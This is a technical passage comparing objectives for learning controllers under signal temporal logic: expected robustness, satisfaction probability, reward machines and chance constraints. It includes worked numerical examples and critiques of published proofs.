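The proof keeps only the first term, so it leaves out the trade of successes for wider margins described in the previous section.

The third assumption doesn't prevent this, because it ranks states and the proposition is about policies. Under this assumption, deeper states are better at every threshold, but a policy in a random environment produces a mixture of states, and the mixture with the best states may also contain more of the worst ones.

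### A small sure goal and a large risky one

A simple example meets all three assumptions but contradicts the proposition. A robot has two moves to reach either of two goal regions next to its starting cell. As in the 2016 study, each cell has a single score, measured at its centre.

A goal region on the left is a single cell that scores 0.1, and the robot can always reach it. A large region on the right has edge cells that score 0.1 and a deep interior that scores 1. If the robot goes right, it has a 60% chance of reaching the edge, and its next move then takes it into the interior. Otherwise it falls into a pit just short of the edge and stays there. The pit and the starting cell both score −0.1.

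| Policy | Possible ρ | Expected robustness | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.1 always | 0.1 | **1** |
| Go right | 1 (60% of runs) or −0.1 (40%) | **0.56** | 0.6 |

Going right has more than five times the expected robustness but fails on 40% of runs. The assumptions all hold. Every cell is entirely inside or outside a goal, scores stay between −0.1 and 1, and the interior scores at least as well as the edge and the small region, which score at least as well as the cells outside. The robot also never skips a cell, which is another requirement in Jones and colleagues' work. The pit therefore has to be in front of the large region, since a robot that fell in after crossing the edge would already have satisfied the task.

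The proof goes wrong by holding the margin of success fixed while *p* changes. In this example, the safe policy always succeeds with a margin of 0.1, and the depth of failure is 0.1. Going right lowers *p* from 1 to 0.6. If the margin of success stayed at 0.1, this would reduce the average from 0.1 to 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. But going right also raises the margin to 1, so the true average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.56. Going right would have the higher average even if it succeeded only 19% of the time.

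The objectives conflict in this example because the deadline makes the robot choose between a safe success in the small region and a riskier, higher-scoring one in the large region. With four moves, the robot could visit the small region, come back and then try the large one. "Eventually" keeps the best score of the run, so the robot would be sure of at least 0.1 and could try for a higher score without risking failure.

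The proposition holds, for example, when every success has the same margin and every failure the same depth, because expected robustness then depends only on *p* and the derivative in the proof is valid. The 2016 patrol nearly meets this condition, since all its successes score 0.5.

It also holds when each action has only one possible outcome. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that every policy that maximizes the expected value of their robustness reward satisfies the task with probability 1 if the environment has no randomness after the start, the set of actions is finite, and almost every starting state allows a run with a positive score. Without randomness, a policy can choose the best available run, and a run with a positive score is a success. The robot in the example can't do this, because its attempt to reach the interior may fail.

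### What the 2016 learner was maximizing

The 2016 study has a separate problem, because its rewards don't correspond to either of the objectives it compares. Q-learning needs a sum of rewards over steps, but the robustness of an "eventually" run is a maximum, so Aksaray and colleagues replaced the maximum with a standard approximation called log-sum-exp:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) · log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

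The approximation is never too low, and it is too high by at most log(n)/β. A larger β makes it more accurate, and they used β = 50. They dropped the logarithm and the factor 1/β to leave a sum, which suits Q-learning. If ρₜ is the robustness of the inner condition at step *t*, the learner gets a reward of e^(βρₜ) at each step of an "eventually" task and −e^(−βρₜ) at each step of an "always" task, where the run's robustness is a minimum.

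The justification is that the logarithm always increases with its input, so the same policy should be best with or without it. This is true when comparing two individual runs, and therefore for systems without randomness, but not when comparing averages over random runs. Suppose one policy gives a sum of 1 or 100 with equal probability, and another always gives 20. The first policy has the higher average sum, 50.5 compared with 20. But if we average the logarithm of the sum instead, the first policy gets log 10, which is lower than the second policy's log 20.

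For "eventually", the best step dominates the sum when β is large, so the learner roughly maximizes the average of e^(50ρ) over runs. Economists call this an exponential utility, and it belongs to the entropic risk family of objectives. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) treats a positive exponent as risk-seeking and a negative one as risk-averse. By that standard, the 2016 robustness reward is risk-seeking for "eventually" tasks and risk-averse for "always" tasks.

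The effect is large at β = 50, where an extra 0.1 of robustness multiplies the reward by e⁵, or about 148. In the example with the two goal regions, the small region gives a reward of e⁵ and the interior of the large one gives e⁵⁰. The learner would therefore go right even if its chance of getting there were only about 3 in 10²⁰. Maximizing expected robustness also leads to a bad gamble here, but only when the chance is above about 18%.

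For "always" tasks, the learner's attitude to risk is reversed. Suppose one policy always keeps a margin of 0.1, while a second keeps a margin of 1 on all but one run in 10,000, where it misses by 0.1. Counting only the worst step of each run, the average penalty is about 0.007 for the first policy and 0.015 for the second. The learner therefore chooses the first policy, which never fails, even though its expected robustness is 0.1 and the second's is almost 1.

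The exponential penalizes deep failures far more than shallow ones, so it can work against a designer who wants reliability. A policy that misses by 0.1 on every run has an average penalty of about 148. A policy that misses by 0.5 once in a million runs, and otherwise succeeds comfortably, has an average penalty of about 72,000, so the learner selects the policy that always fails.

The probability version uses the same formulas, with ρₜ replaced by 1 if the inner condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In an "eventually" task, each satisfying step gives a reward of e⁵⁰ and every other step gives 1. The learner is in effect maximizing the expected number of satisfying steps, while the task requires only one. Suppose a robot must reach a dock within ten steps. One route always gets it there, but only on the last step. Another gets it there 30% of the time, early enough to spend eight steps at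 the dock. The reliable route averages 1 step at the dock and the unreliable one averages 2.4, so the learner takes the unreliable route.

In an "always" task, each violating step adds a penalty of 1 and the other steps add almost nothing, so the learner minimizes the expected number of violating steps. On ten-step drives, a controller that leaves its lane for one step every time has an expected penalty of 1. A controller that stays in its lane on 80% of drives and is outside it for all ten steps on the rest has an expected penalty of 2. The learner therefore picks the first controller, even though it fails on every drive and the second succeeds on 80% of them.

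Raising β doesn't fix this, because it changes the value of a satisfying step, not the number of steps. Aksaray and colleagues state a theorem that the policy from the approximate problem loses at most log(n)/β in satisfaction probability compared with the true optimum. For ten steps and β = 50, this bound is less than 0.05, but the unreliable route to the dock loses 0.7. The theorem relies on the argument that the logarithm makes no difference.

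It is also inconsistent with the patrol results if the learner had converged. The theorem's limit there is log(13)/50, or 0.051, but the probability learner finished 0.204 behind the other policy.

Even so, the distortions were fairly harmless in these experiments. In the reachability task, the corner was easy to reach, so even an extremely risk-seeking learner had no risks to take. In the patrol, A and B touch diagonally and form a two-by-two block with two neighbouring cells. As long as the agent stays inside the block, each window either succeeds with a score of 0.5 or fails with a score of −0.5. The penalty for each failed window is then e²⁵ under the robustness reward and 1 under the probability reward, with almost no penalty for successes. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the two learners had practically the same target there.

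The rewards differ once the agent leaves the block. If it stays two cells away from A or B for a whole window, the window scores −1.5 and the robustness penalty jumps to e⁷⁵, while the probability penalty is still 1. The robustness learner is therefore pushed strongly back towards the block, while the probability learner gets no push, which is a concrete example of the partial-credit explanation.

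### What later work kept and what it changed

Later papers also drop the logarithm. Venkataraman and colleagues do so in their appendix, with the same justification and bound on the loss. They train only for probability and leave robustness to future work, so they don't repeat the comparison.

Wang and colleagues compare two objectives, and they also drop the logarithm. They state that the approximate policy converges to the true optimum as β goes to infinity, but the dock example contradicts this. They note that with a large β, the exponential makes the reward very large for positive scores and close to zero otherwise, which narrows the gap between their two objectives. They don't discuss how it changes the attitude to risk.

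One of their observations looks like step counting. Their reachability task requires the robot to stay in the goal region for only two steps, but the trained robot takes the shortest path there and stays until the end of the mission. Their requirement that runs tolerate delays may partly explain this, but a reward for each satisfying step would produce the same behaviour. The behaviour is harmless here because the quickest route was also a good one.

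Other researchers avoided the problem by using a different kind of learner or a different objective. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) also smooths robustness with log-sum-exp but keeps the logarithm, which is possible because policy search can score a whole run at once. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021) add the relevant history to the state, so that a run satisfies the formula by reaching certain states, and then require a minimum probability of reaching them.

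The experimental ranking has not held up as a general rule either. Bozkurt and colleagues trained learners with rewards for satisfaction probability that also give feedback along the way, and these learners mostly reached higher satisfaction rates than learners trained on robustness. They also had a better memory of the task, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. But it does show that a learner can aim at satisfaction probability without the blind search that held back the probability learner in 2015.

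## Learning to maximize the probability of satisfaction

The simplest way to train for satisfaction probability is to give the learner a reward of 1 at the end of a run that satisfies the formula and 0 at the end of any other run. If *p* is the satisfaction probability, the expected return is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so the policy with the highest expected return is the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Unlike expected robustness, this return doesn't depend on the units of the predicates.

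*Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) gives a practical reason to prefer maximizing the probability of satisfaction. The minimum and maximum in the robustness rules make expected robustness hard to calculate analytically. A probability is also a more natural measure of a controller's behaviour if the controller describes its surroundings with probability distributions.

The return equals *p* only without discounting. Most learning algorithms multiply a reward that arrives after *t* steps by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. This doesn't change how policies rank if the reward always arrives at the same step. But if the reward arrives as soon as the task is complete, earlier successes count more. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always succeeds at step 100 has a return of 0.37, while one that succeeds at step 10 in half its runs has a return of 0.45.

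### Why the reward is hard to find

*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) describes a car that travels at 10 m/s and brakes at a constant rate. It must stop in a parking area 10 to 20 m ahead without entering the grass beyond. Any deceleration between 2.5 and 5 m/s² succeeds and every other value fails. At 2.4 m/s² the car stops 83 cm past the parking area, and at 1 m/s² it stops 30 m past it. Both runs get a reward of 0, so the learner gets no signal that the first was closer.

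Randomness helps a little. Suppose the actual deceleration varies around the chosen value with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². A learner that chooses 2.4 m/s² then succeeds on 16% of runs and can learn that braking harder is better. A learner that chooses 2.0 m/s² succeeds about three times in ten million runs, so in practice it still receives only zeros.

Robustness gives partial credit for near misses, but this may not be enough on long tasks. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025), which also aims to maximize satisfaction probability, tests several rewards on ten tasks for a point moving in a plane. With robustness at the end of the run as the only reward, the average success rate was 11.7%. Adding a penalty for breaking constraints raised it to 46.9%, and also rewarding progress toward the current subgoal raised it to 84.6%. *TGPO* can reward this progress because it fixes a timetable in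 advance, such as "reach A at step 35 and B at step 120". The extra rewards guide the search, but the policy that maximizes the total reward need not be the one most likely to succeed.

### What the learner has to remember

Because the reward depends on the whole run, the learner needs some history and a clock as well as the current state. The 84.6% success rate that Meng and colleagues reported came from a learner whose state included a clock and flags for progress so far. The rate was 47.5% without the flags and 11.4% with neither the flags nor the clock.

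The 2015 and 2016 studies use the most direct form of memory, a window of recent states. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) avoids the window by adding only the time to the state. The method first computes a tube, a moving region chosen so that any run that stays inside it satisfies the formula. At each step, the learner's reward is the state's distance from the edge of the tube, counted as negative outside it.

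Their system has no randomness, and their reward isn't designed to maximize a probability. The reward adds up margins over time, so good steps can offset bad ones. In a tube with a radius of 1 m, a run that spends nine steps at the centre and one step 1 m outside scores 8. A run that stays halfway to the edge for all ten steps scores 5, although only the second run is guaranteed to satisfy the task.

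Reward machines offer a more compact memory. A reward machine is a small automaton that changes state when certain events occur and determines the reward from those changes. *About Time* (2025) added clocks to reward machines so that rewards can depend on precise timing. Bozkurt and colleagues (2026) build the machine, including its clocks, directly from an STL formula. They mainly aim to maximize satisfaction probability, because maximizing expected robustness can favour policies that often fail.

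### From a formula to a reward machine

Bozkurt and colleagues illustrate the construction with a robot on a line. The robot must eventually reach the region between positions 3 and 5 and, from some point on, return within one time unit whenever it leaves.

They first translate the formula into a one-clock alternating timed automaton. The automaton's locations record progress on the task, and its next location depends on which predicates hold and on the clock's value. "Alternating" means that the automaton can have both "or" branches, where at least one option must lead to acceptance, and "and" branches, where it splits into copies that must all lead to acceptance.

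In the example, the automaton splits whenever the robot is outside the region. One copy stays in the main location to handle later departures. The other resets its clock and ends in an accepting location if the robot returns within one time unit, or in a rejecting location otherwise.

The next step is to add the automaton's state to the robot's state. The learner receives a list of clock readings, each with weights that show how much of the automaton is in each location. The weights sum to 1, and an "and" branch divides its weight equally between the copies. At an "or" branch, the learner chooses an option as an extra action, which here means choosing when the "from some point on" part begins.

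Finally, the reward at each step is a small number *r* times the total weight in accepting locations. This scheme comes from Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It discounts later rewards by 1 − *r* after an accepting step and by only 1 − *r*² after any other step. A run that is in accepting locations from the first step onward has a return of

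r + r(1 − r) + r(1 − r)² + … = 1

and a run that never reaches one has a return of 0. This spreads the 0/1 reward over the whole run.

Other runs get values in between, but a smaller *r* moves these values closer to 0 or 1. A run that takes 100 steps to reach an accepting location and then stays there gets 0.37 with *r* = 0.1 and 0.99 with *r* = 0.01. A run that has ten accepting steps and then fails for good gets at most 0.65 with *r* = 0.1 and 0.10 with *r* = 0.01. For linear temporal logic, which has no numerical deadlines, the 2019 paper proves that the expected return approaches the probability of meeting the automaton's acceptance condition as the discount factors approach 1.

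### What a return below 1 doesn't guarantee

The STL version has a weaker guarantee. At an "or" branch, the learner may choose the wrong option and lose reward on a run that satisfies the formula. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore describe the expected return as a lower bound on the satisfaction probability.

But the "and" branches can shift the return in the opposite direction. They divide the weight, so a failed copy loses only its own share of the reward. Suppose a task has two requirements, each with half the weight. A policy that always meets the first and never the second has a return of about 0.5, although it never satisfies the task. A policy that meets both on 40% of runs and neither on the rest has a return of about 0.4, so maximizing the return favors the first policy.

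The paper's formal guarantee avoids this problem because it covers only policies with an expected return of 1, which satisfy the formula with probability 1. No run can have a return above 1, so an expected return of 1 requires the full reward at every step, which means no failed copy can have any weight.

This condition is hard to meet. A robot that has to visit one region and then another gets no reward on the way, so its return is below 1 even if it always succeeds. The guarantee doesn't extend to a policy with a return of 0.99.

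The experiments also depart from the theory by applying a discount factor of 0.99 after every step, whether or not the step is accepting. Taking 100 steps to reach an accepting location then cuts the return to 0.37, so a fast, unreliable policy can have a higher return than a slow, reliable one.

### Bringing the margin back in

So far, the reward machine uses only whether each predicate is true and ignores its margin. To include the margin, Bozkurt and colleagues treat each predicate's value as noisy. A predicate with margin *z* then holds with probability *h*(*z*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *z* increases. In their worked example, *h*(*z*) is 0.5 + *z*, clipped to [0, 1], and *r* is 0.1.

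| Position | Weight accepted | Weight awaiting a return | Weight rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At the first observation, the learner marks the start of the "from some point on" part, which moves all the weight to the main location. At 3.1, the robot is 0.1 inside the region, so it counts as inside with probability 0.6. The other 0.4 counts as a departure and splits equally between the main location and a copy with a new clock. At 5.0, the robot is exactly on the edge, so half of each weight counts as outside. At 3.8, the robot is well inside, but the first of the two clocks has passed one time unit, so the 0.1 still waiting there is permanently rejected. That weight is lost because the robot had been close to the edge, even though it was in the region at each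 of the last three observations.

This brings back a limited trade-off between margin and success. In a task with one predicate, checked once, a policy that always succeeds with a margin of 0.1 scores 0.6. A policy that succeeds with a margin of 0.5 on 70% of runs and misses by 0.5 on the rest scores 0.7, so the learner chooses it over the policy that never fails. But margins above 0.5 add nothing to the score, so a few successes with very large margins can't make up for many failures. The width of the band where margin affects the score depends on the units, so the designer again has to choose a scale.

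The shape of *h* matters too. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which in theory never reaches 0 or 1. At a margin of 5, it treats a true predicate as false with probability 0.0067. Over 500 steps of an "always" task at that margin, the chance of at least one false violation is 97%.

They also give an upper bound on the difference between the soft return and the 0/1 return. With one predicate and a discount factor of 0.99 in accepting locations, the bound is 0.005 if the signal stays 10 units from the threshold and 0.40 if it stays 5 units away. The bound gets smaller with more predicates, which can't be right in general. For "eventually *a* or *b*", a mistake about either predicate is enough to accept a failed run, so a second predicate makes errors more likely.

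### What the experiments found

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their reward machines on five simulated systems, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. In each, a position signal *x* had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3, while staying between −6 and 6 throughout. A harder task also required *x* to return to the range from −2 to 2 within 30 steps of any visit to a target. Runs lasted up to 500 steps.

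At every step, the competing learners received a reward equal to the robustness of the run up to that point. Some took the last 5, 50 or 500 values of *x* as input, and another used a recurrent network, which learns what to remember. On the easier task, the reward-machine learners quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and did better than the others on every system except one robot arm, where the others were competitive. On the harder task, the competing learners did much worse, while the reward-machine learners reached the best possible rate or came close.

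The competing learners had a different kind of memory. They also maximized a discounted sum of running scores, which isn't exactly the expected robustness of the finished run.

A second comparison, between soft predicates and true-or-false ones, isolates the effect of rewarding margin. The soft version typically achieved higher robustness with generally similar satisfaction rates, so rewarding margin reduced success little or not at all in these tasks.

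The two goals were unlikely to conflict in these tasks. A visit to a target gets full weight only at least 1 unit inside it, and weight is lost within 1 unit of an unsafe region. Turning around anywhere between 4 and 5 meets both conditions, and this range includes 4.5, where robustness reaches its maximum possible value of 1.5. The standard versions of these simulators are also random mainly in their starting positions, so a controller rarely has to choose between a safe action and a risky one.

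Bozkurt and colleagues count every negative score as 0 in their averages, so the reported robustness scores don't show how badly a policy fails. A policy that scores 1.5 on half its runs and −10 on the other half would be listed at 0.75, although its expected robustness is −4.25.

Soft predicates also appear to help with rare rewards, but only for some learning algorithms. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin used algorithms that calculate the reward's gradient through the simulator, meaning how a small change in each action would change the reward. With soft rewards, these algorithms learned near-optimal policies on four simulated systems. With 0/1 rewards, they found no reasonable policy for the two most complex robots. Soft rewards made no difference to the performance of PPO and SAC, two standard algorithms that don't use these gradients. That result is consistent with the STL experiments, where training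 with PPO on soft predicates changed the margins more than the satisfaction rates.

### Asking for a minimum margin or a tolerance for delay

A designer can also ask for a margin without averaging robustness, by giving a reward of 1 only when the robustness ρ exceeds a chosen value *c*. Maximizing the expected reward then maximizes P(ρ > *c*), the probability of satisfying a tightened version of the task, so the same learning methods apply.

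The choice of *c* can change which policy is best. For the three policies compared earlier, *c* = 0.1 rules out C, which succeeds by only a centimetre, and B has the highest probability, 0.99. With *c* = 1, B never qualifies and A is best, with 0.90. If *c* is higher than any run can score, every policy gets 0 and the learner can't tell them apart. For an existing controller, Bartocci and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of ρ by simulation, which lets a designer check every value of *c* with the same set of runs.

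Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use such thresholds as events inside a reward machine, which can, for example, change state when the robustness of a formula is at least β. During a run, they calculate the range of values that its final robustness could still take. If a car in the lane-keeping task has already strayed 1 m from its path, its final robustness can't be above 1.25, but it could still be much lower. Low robustness can therefore trigger an event immediately, while high robustness is certain only once the time window has ended. They recommend short formulas for events and use long ones to evaluate complete runs.

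The threshold can also apply to time, as in the delay-tolerant objective that Wang and colleagues used. That objective is still the average of a 0/1 score, but the learner's memory has to cover as many extra steps as the longest delay.

For the policies they trained this way, how much the success rate fell when runs also had to tolerate a delay depended on the task. In the reachability task, the share of runs that would have satisfied the formula with any delay of up to two steps was only 0.4 percentage points below the ordinary success rate. In the patrol task, it was almost 10 points below, with a delay of only one step. This makes sense because the first robot could stay at its goal, while the second had to keep revisiting two regions every three steps.

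### How clipping turns an average into a probability

Clipping robustness to a narrow band around zero gives almost the same objective as the 0/1 reward. Suppose every score above ε counts as ε and every score below −ε counts as −ε. If no run falls inside the band, the average clipped score is

ε·p − ε·(1 − p) = ε·(2p − 1)

Dividing by ε gives 2*p* − 1, which ranks policies in the same order as *p*. Runs inside the band make this inexact, but each changes the rescaled score by less than 1, so

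|E[clipped ρ]/ε − (2p − 1)| ≤ P(|ρ| < ε)

If no runs score exactly zero, the share of runs inside the band goes to zero as ε shrinks, so the rescaled average approaches 2*p* − 1.

How narrow the band must be depends on the policies. With ε = 0.1, C's ordinary successes fall inside the band and count for only 0.01 each. Its average clipped score is about 0.009, compared with 0.08 for A and 0.098 for B. C therefore ranks last despite having the highest satisfaction probability, whereas it ranks first with ε = 0.01.

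The soft predicates in the worked example are a form of clipping. For a task with one predicate, checked once, averaging 0.5 + *z* clipped to between 0 and 1 is the same as averaging ρ clipped at ±0.5 and then adding 0.5.

A very narrow band also brings back the problem of rare rewards, because nearly every failed run gets the same score. A wider band gives the learner more guidance but moves the objective further from satisfaction probability.

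### What the objective ignores

Satisfaction probability depends only on the sign of ρ, so it ignores both the narrow margin of policy C's successes and the depth of its failures. In an "always stay in the lane" task, it also gives the learner no reason to steer back after crossing the line, because the run has already failed and every continuation has value 0. Expected robustness still gives the learner a reason to limit the deviation. In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues end a run when it violates the safety rule, so their controllers also get no practice at recovering.

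When no policy can satisfy the task, all policies have a satisfaction probability of zero. A nearly impossible task can be more dangerous, because a policy with even a tiny chance of success is then preferred to any policy with none, whatever its other consequences. Suppose a robot can't reach its dock in time by the normal route, but a shortcut down a staircase would get it there once in a thousand attempts and wreck it otherwise. A policy that maximizes satisfaction probability would take the staircase.

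### When the objective avoids risk and when it seeks it

The staircase is an extreme case of a general pattern, which is easiest to see when ρ has a normal distribution (the bell curve). If its mean is μ and its standard deviation is σ, then

P(ρ > 0) = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below *x*. Only the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation matters.

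| Mean ρ | Satisfaction probability, deviation 1 | Satisfaction probability, deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

When the mean is positive, more variation pushes more runs below zero, so the objective is risk-averse. When the mean is negative, more variation lifts more runs above zero, so it is risk-seeking. Expected robustness is the same for both deviations in each row.

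Risk-seeking can make failures much worse. With a mean of −1, doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the chance of success from 16% to 31%, but it also raises the chance of a score below −3 from 2% to 16%. Maximizing satisfaction probability can also favor a policy with a lower mean if its scores vary more. A policy with mean −1.5 and standard deviation 3 has a 31% chance of success, so it ranks above the policy with mean −1 and standard deviation 1.

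The normal distribution only roughly approximates the distribution of scores for most STL tasks. It can be exact when the task checks one quantity at one moment, but a lane-keeping score can't exceed 2.25, and the minimum over a long run usually has a skewed distribution.

The same ratio appears in finance. Under Roy's "safety first" rule, an investor chooses the asset whose return is least likely to fall below a disaster level. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) notes that when returns are normally distributed, this means maximizing the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return (usually measured above a benchmark) divided by the standard deviation of returns.

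Drivers with a deadline face a similar choice. In *Stochastic Shortest Paths Via Quasi-convex Maximization*, Nikolova, Kelner and colleagues look for the route most likely to get a driver there on time when travel times are normally distributed. *Approximation Algorithms for Route Planning with Nonlinear Objectives* (2015) describes this objective as capturing risk-averse behaviour, but it does so only when the driver has time to spare.

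Suppose two routes both take 30 minutes on average, with standard deviations of 1 and 4 minutes. With 32 minutes left, the steady route arrives on time with probability 0.98 and the variable one with probability 0.69. With 28 minutes left, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.31, so the variable route is better. A controller that maximizes satisfaction probability can likewise be cautious while on schedule and take more risk when it falls behind.

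## Requiring a minimum probability with chance constraints

A controller that maximizes satisfaction probability will accept any cost for a slightly higher chance of success. Often a designer only needs success to be likely enough, and would rather use the remaining freedom to save energy or keep a wider margin. A chance constraint expresses this preference:

maximize E[R] subject to P(ρ > 0) ≥ 1 − δ

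As before, δ is the risk budget. R is the quantity the designer wants to maximize, such as the energy saved. R can also be ρ itself, in which case the policy has the highest expected robustness among those that succeed often enough.

In *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues (2017) allow different formulas in the constraint and the objective. They put a requirement in the constraint if only satisfaction matters, and in the objective if the margin matters too. For example, a delivery robot might have to avoid people with probability at least 0.99 while maximizing its average margin on the delivery deadline.

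The chance constraint is a condition on value-at-risk (VaR). If at most a share δ of runs fail, then the VaR of ρ at α = δ is at least zero. This constrains one point of the distribution, and the rest depends on the objective.

### A guarantee for each step or for the whole run

Early work applied the minimum probability to individual predicates. *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2015; conference version 2016) introduced a probabilistic version of STL in which a predicate counts as true at a given moment if, by the controller's current estimate, it holds with probability above 1 − ε. "Always", "eventually" and the other operators combine these truth values as in ordinary STL.

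One of their examples is a quadrotor that flies under a ceiling whose position it has to learn from its sensors. At every moment, it must be in the safe region with probability above 0.95. The probability that the whole flight is safe can be much lower. If the errors at different steps are independent, a flight of 50 steps that just meets the requirement is safe with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If instead every flight has 21 steps and fails at exactly one of them, chosen at random, each step still meets the requirement because it is safe on 95.2% of flights, but the probability of a safe flight is zero.

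The same rule is too strict for "eventually". A robot with ten independent chances to reach its goal, each with probability 0.5, succeeds on 99.9% of runs. But no single step has a success probability of at least 0.95, so the formula counts as violated.

The per-step rule makes more sense when the uncertainty is about one fixed fact, such as the height of the ceiling. If the quadrotor misjudges the height, it probably does so at every step, so the failures occur on the same flights. Even then, the probability is only as accurate as the belief used to compute it. Sadigh and Kapoor report that the quadrotor initially overestimated the ceiling's height and would have crashed if it had never updated its estimate.

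*Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic* (Jha, Raman and Sadigh, 2018) addresses the same problem of a controller with imperfect information about its surroundings. Its logic, which Jha and Raman had presented in an earlier conference paper, extends linear temporal logic instead of STL.

Per-predicate constraints are easy to compute. If a margin is normally distributed, it is positive with probability 0.95 exactly when its mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. The planner can therefore replace the probabilistic constraint with a deterministic one that requires the average path to keep that distance from the boundary.

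Farahani and colleagues instead constrain the whole formula, requiring a complete run to satisfy it with probability at least 1 − δ. Designers usually mean this when they call a controller reliable. However, this probability is much harder to compute because it depends on how the errors at different steps are related.

### Splitting the risk budget

The standard way around this difficulty is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. So if an "always" task has 50 steps and δ = 0.05, it is enough for each step to fail with probability at most 0.05/50 = 0.001. These 50 constraints on single predicates guarantee that the whole run fails with probability at most 0.05.

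This requires a wider margin. For a normally distributed margin to be negative with probability 0.001, its mean must be 3.09 standard deviations above zero, compared with 1.645 for a single step with the full budget. Suppose a car's position at each step varies around its planned position with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the lane extends 2.25 m to each side of the centre. Considering only the nearer edge, the plan can go 1.43 m off centre with a mean margin of 1.645 standard deviations, but only 0.70 m with a mean margin of 3.09.

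How conservative the union bound is depends on how strongly the errors are correlated across steps. If each step uses its full allowance and the errors are independent, the run fails with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 0.0488, which is close to the bound of 0.05. If the errors are perfectly correlated, all 50 steps fail on the same runs, and the failure rate is 0.001, 50 times lower than the designer's limit. Real tracking errors usually fall between these cases, since a car that is too far left now will probably still be too far left a tenth of a second later.

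The margin also depends heavily on what the designer knows about the noise. *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues, 2020) assumes only the noise's mean and variance. Covering every such distribution requires a margin of √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations, where ε is the failure probability allowed at one step.

| Steps sharing δ = 0.05 | Allowed failure per step | Margin, normal noise | Margin, only mean and variance known |
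|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.645 | 4.36 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 3.09 | 31.6 |
| 500 | 0.0001 | 3.72 | 100 |

With normally distributed noise, ten times as many steps increases the margin by about a fifth. Without that assumption, splitting the risk budget over 50 steps is unworkable in most tasks. Safaoui and colleagues pass the same risk bound to every predicate at every step instead of splitting the budget, so their guarantee for "always" has the same weakness as Sadigh and Kapoor's.

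Their controller still did well in simulations where two vehicles had to avoid an obstacle while staying near each other, and one of them had to reach a goal. With its wider margins, it reached the goal in 98 of 100 simulations, while a planner that ignored the noise reached it in only 16. The allowed risk was 0.1 for each obstacle predicate and 0.5 for each goal predicate, so the controller reached the goal much more reliably than required. Frequent replanning and the cautious margin formula probably both contributed.

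Farahani and colleagues point out that a designer who splits the budget can use unequal shares, as long as they add up to δ. If the road is narrow at only 5 of the 50 steps, those steps could get 0.009 each and the other 45 could share the remaining 0.005. The margin then falls from 3.09 to 2.37 standard deviations at the narrow steps and rises to about 3.7 at the others, where the increase matters little because the road is wide.

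Splitting is more awkward for "eventually". Farahani and colleagues divide the event by the step at which success first comes, and give each step an equal share of the required probability. In a ten-step window with a requirement of 0.95, the first success must come at each step on at least 9.5% of runs. A robot that always arrives at step 3 doesn't meet these conditions, although it never fails. Picking one arrival step and requiring the robot to be at the goal then with high probability is better, as a 2026 reimplementation of the method does.

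They split the budget a second time, across replanning. Their controller plans all *N* remaining steps, applies the first action, observes the result and plans again with one step fewer. Each plan must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ/*N*, given everything observed so far. With *N* = 50 and δ = 0.05, the first plan has a budget of 0.001. Dividing this over its 50 steps leaves 0.00002 per step, which requires a margin of 4.1 standard deviations.

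The second split isn't necessary. If every plan meets its constraint, the last plan's failure probability is at most δ/*N* whatever happened before. The overall failure probability is therefore also at most δ/*N*, so a budget of δ for each plan would have been enough.

A more serious problem arises when their objective includes expected robustness, which they approximate. If the noise has a limited range and a known average, the approximation for an "always" task is the lowest average margin at any step. This can be positive even when every run fails, as in the lane-keeping example with deviations at seconds 4 and 8. For normal noise they use a different formula, which is a valid bound but a poor objective. In its simplest form, for one predicate whose margin has mean *m* and standard deviation σ, the planner minimizes √(*m*² + σ²). This is smallest at *m* = 0, so the objective favours plans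 close to the boundary, and only the chance constraint keeps the plan away from it.

### A tube around the whole run

With a union bound over time steps, checking a task twice as often halves the failure probability allowed at each step, and continuous time has infinitely many moments to check. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by bounding how far the system can stray from its plan over a whole run.

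The method starts with a nominal run, which is the path the system would follow without noise. A feedback controller steers the real system back toward this path whenever it drifts. The method then constructs a tube around the nominal run, wide enough that the real run stays inside it from start to finish with probability at least 1 − δ.

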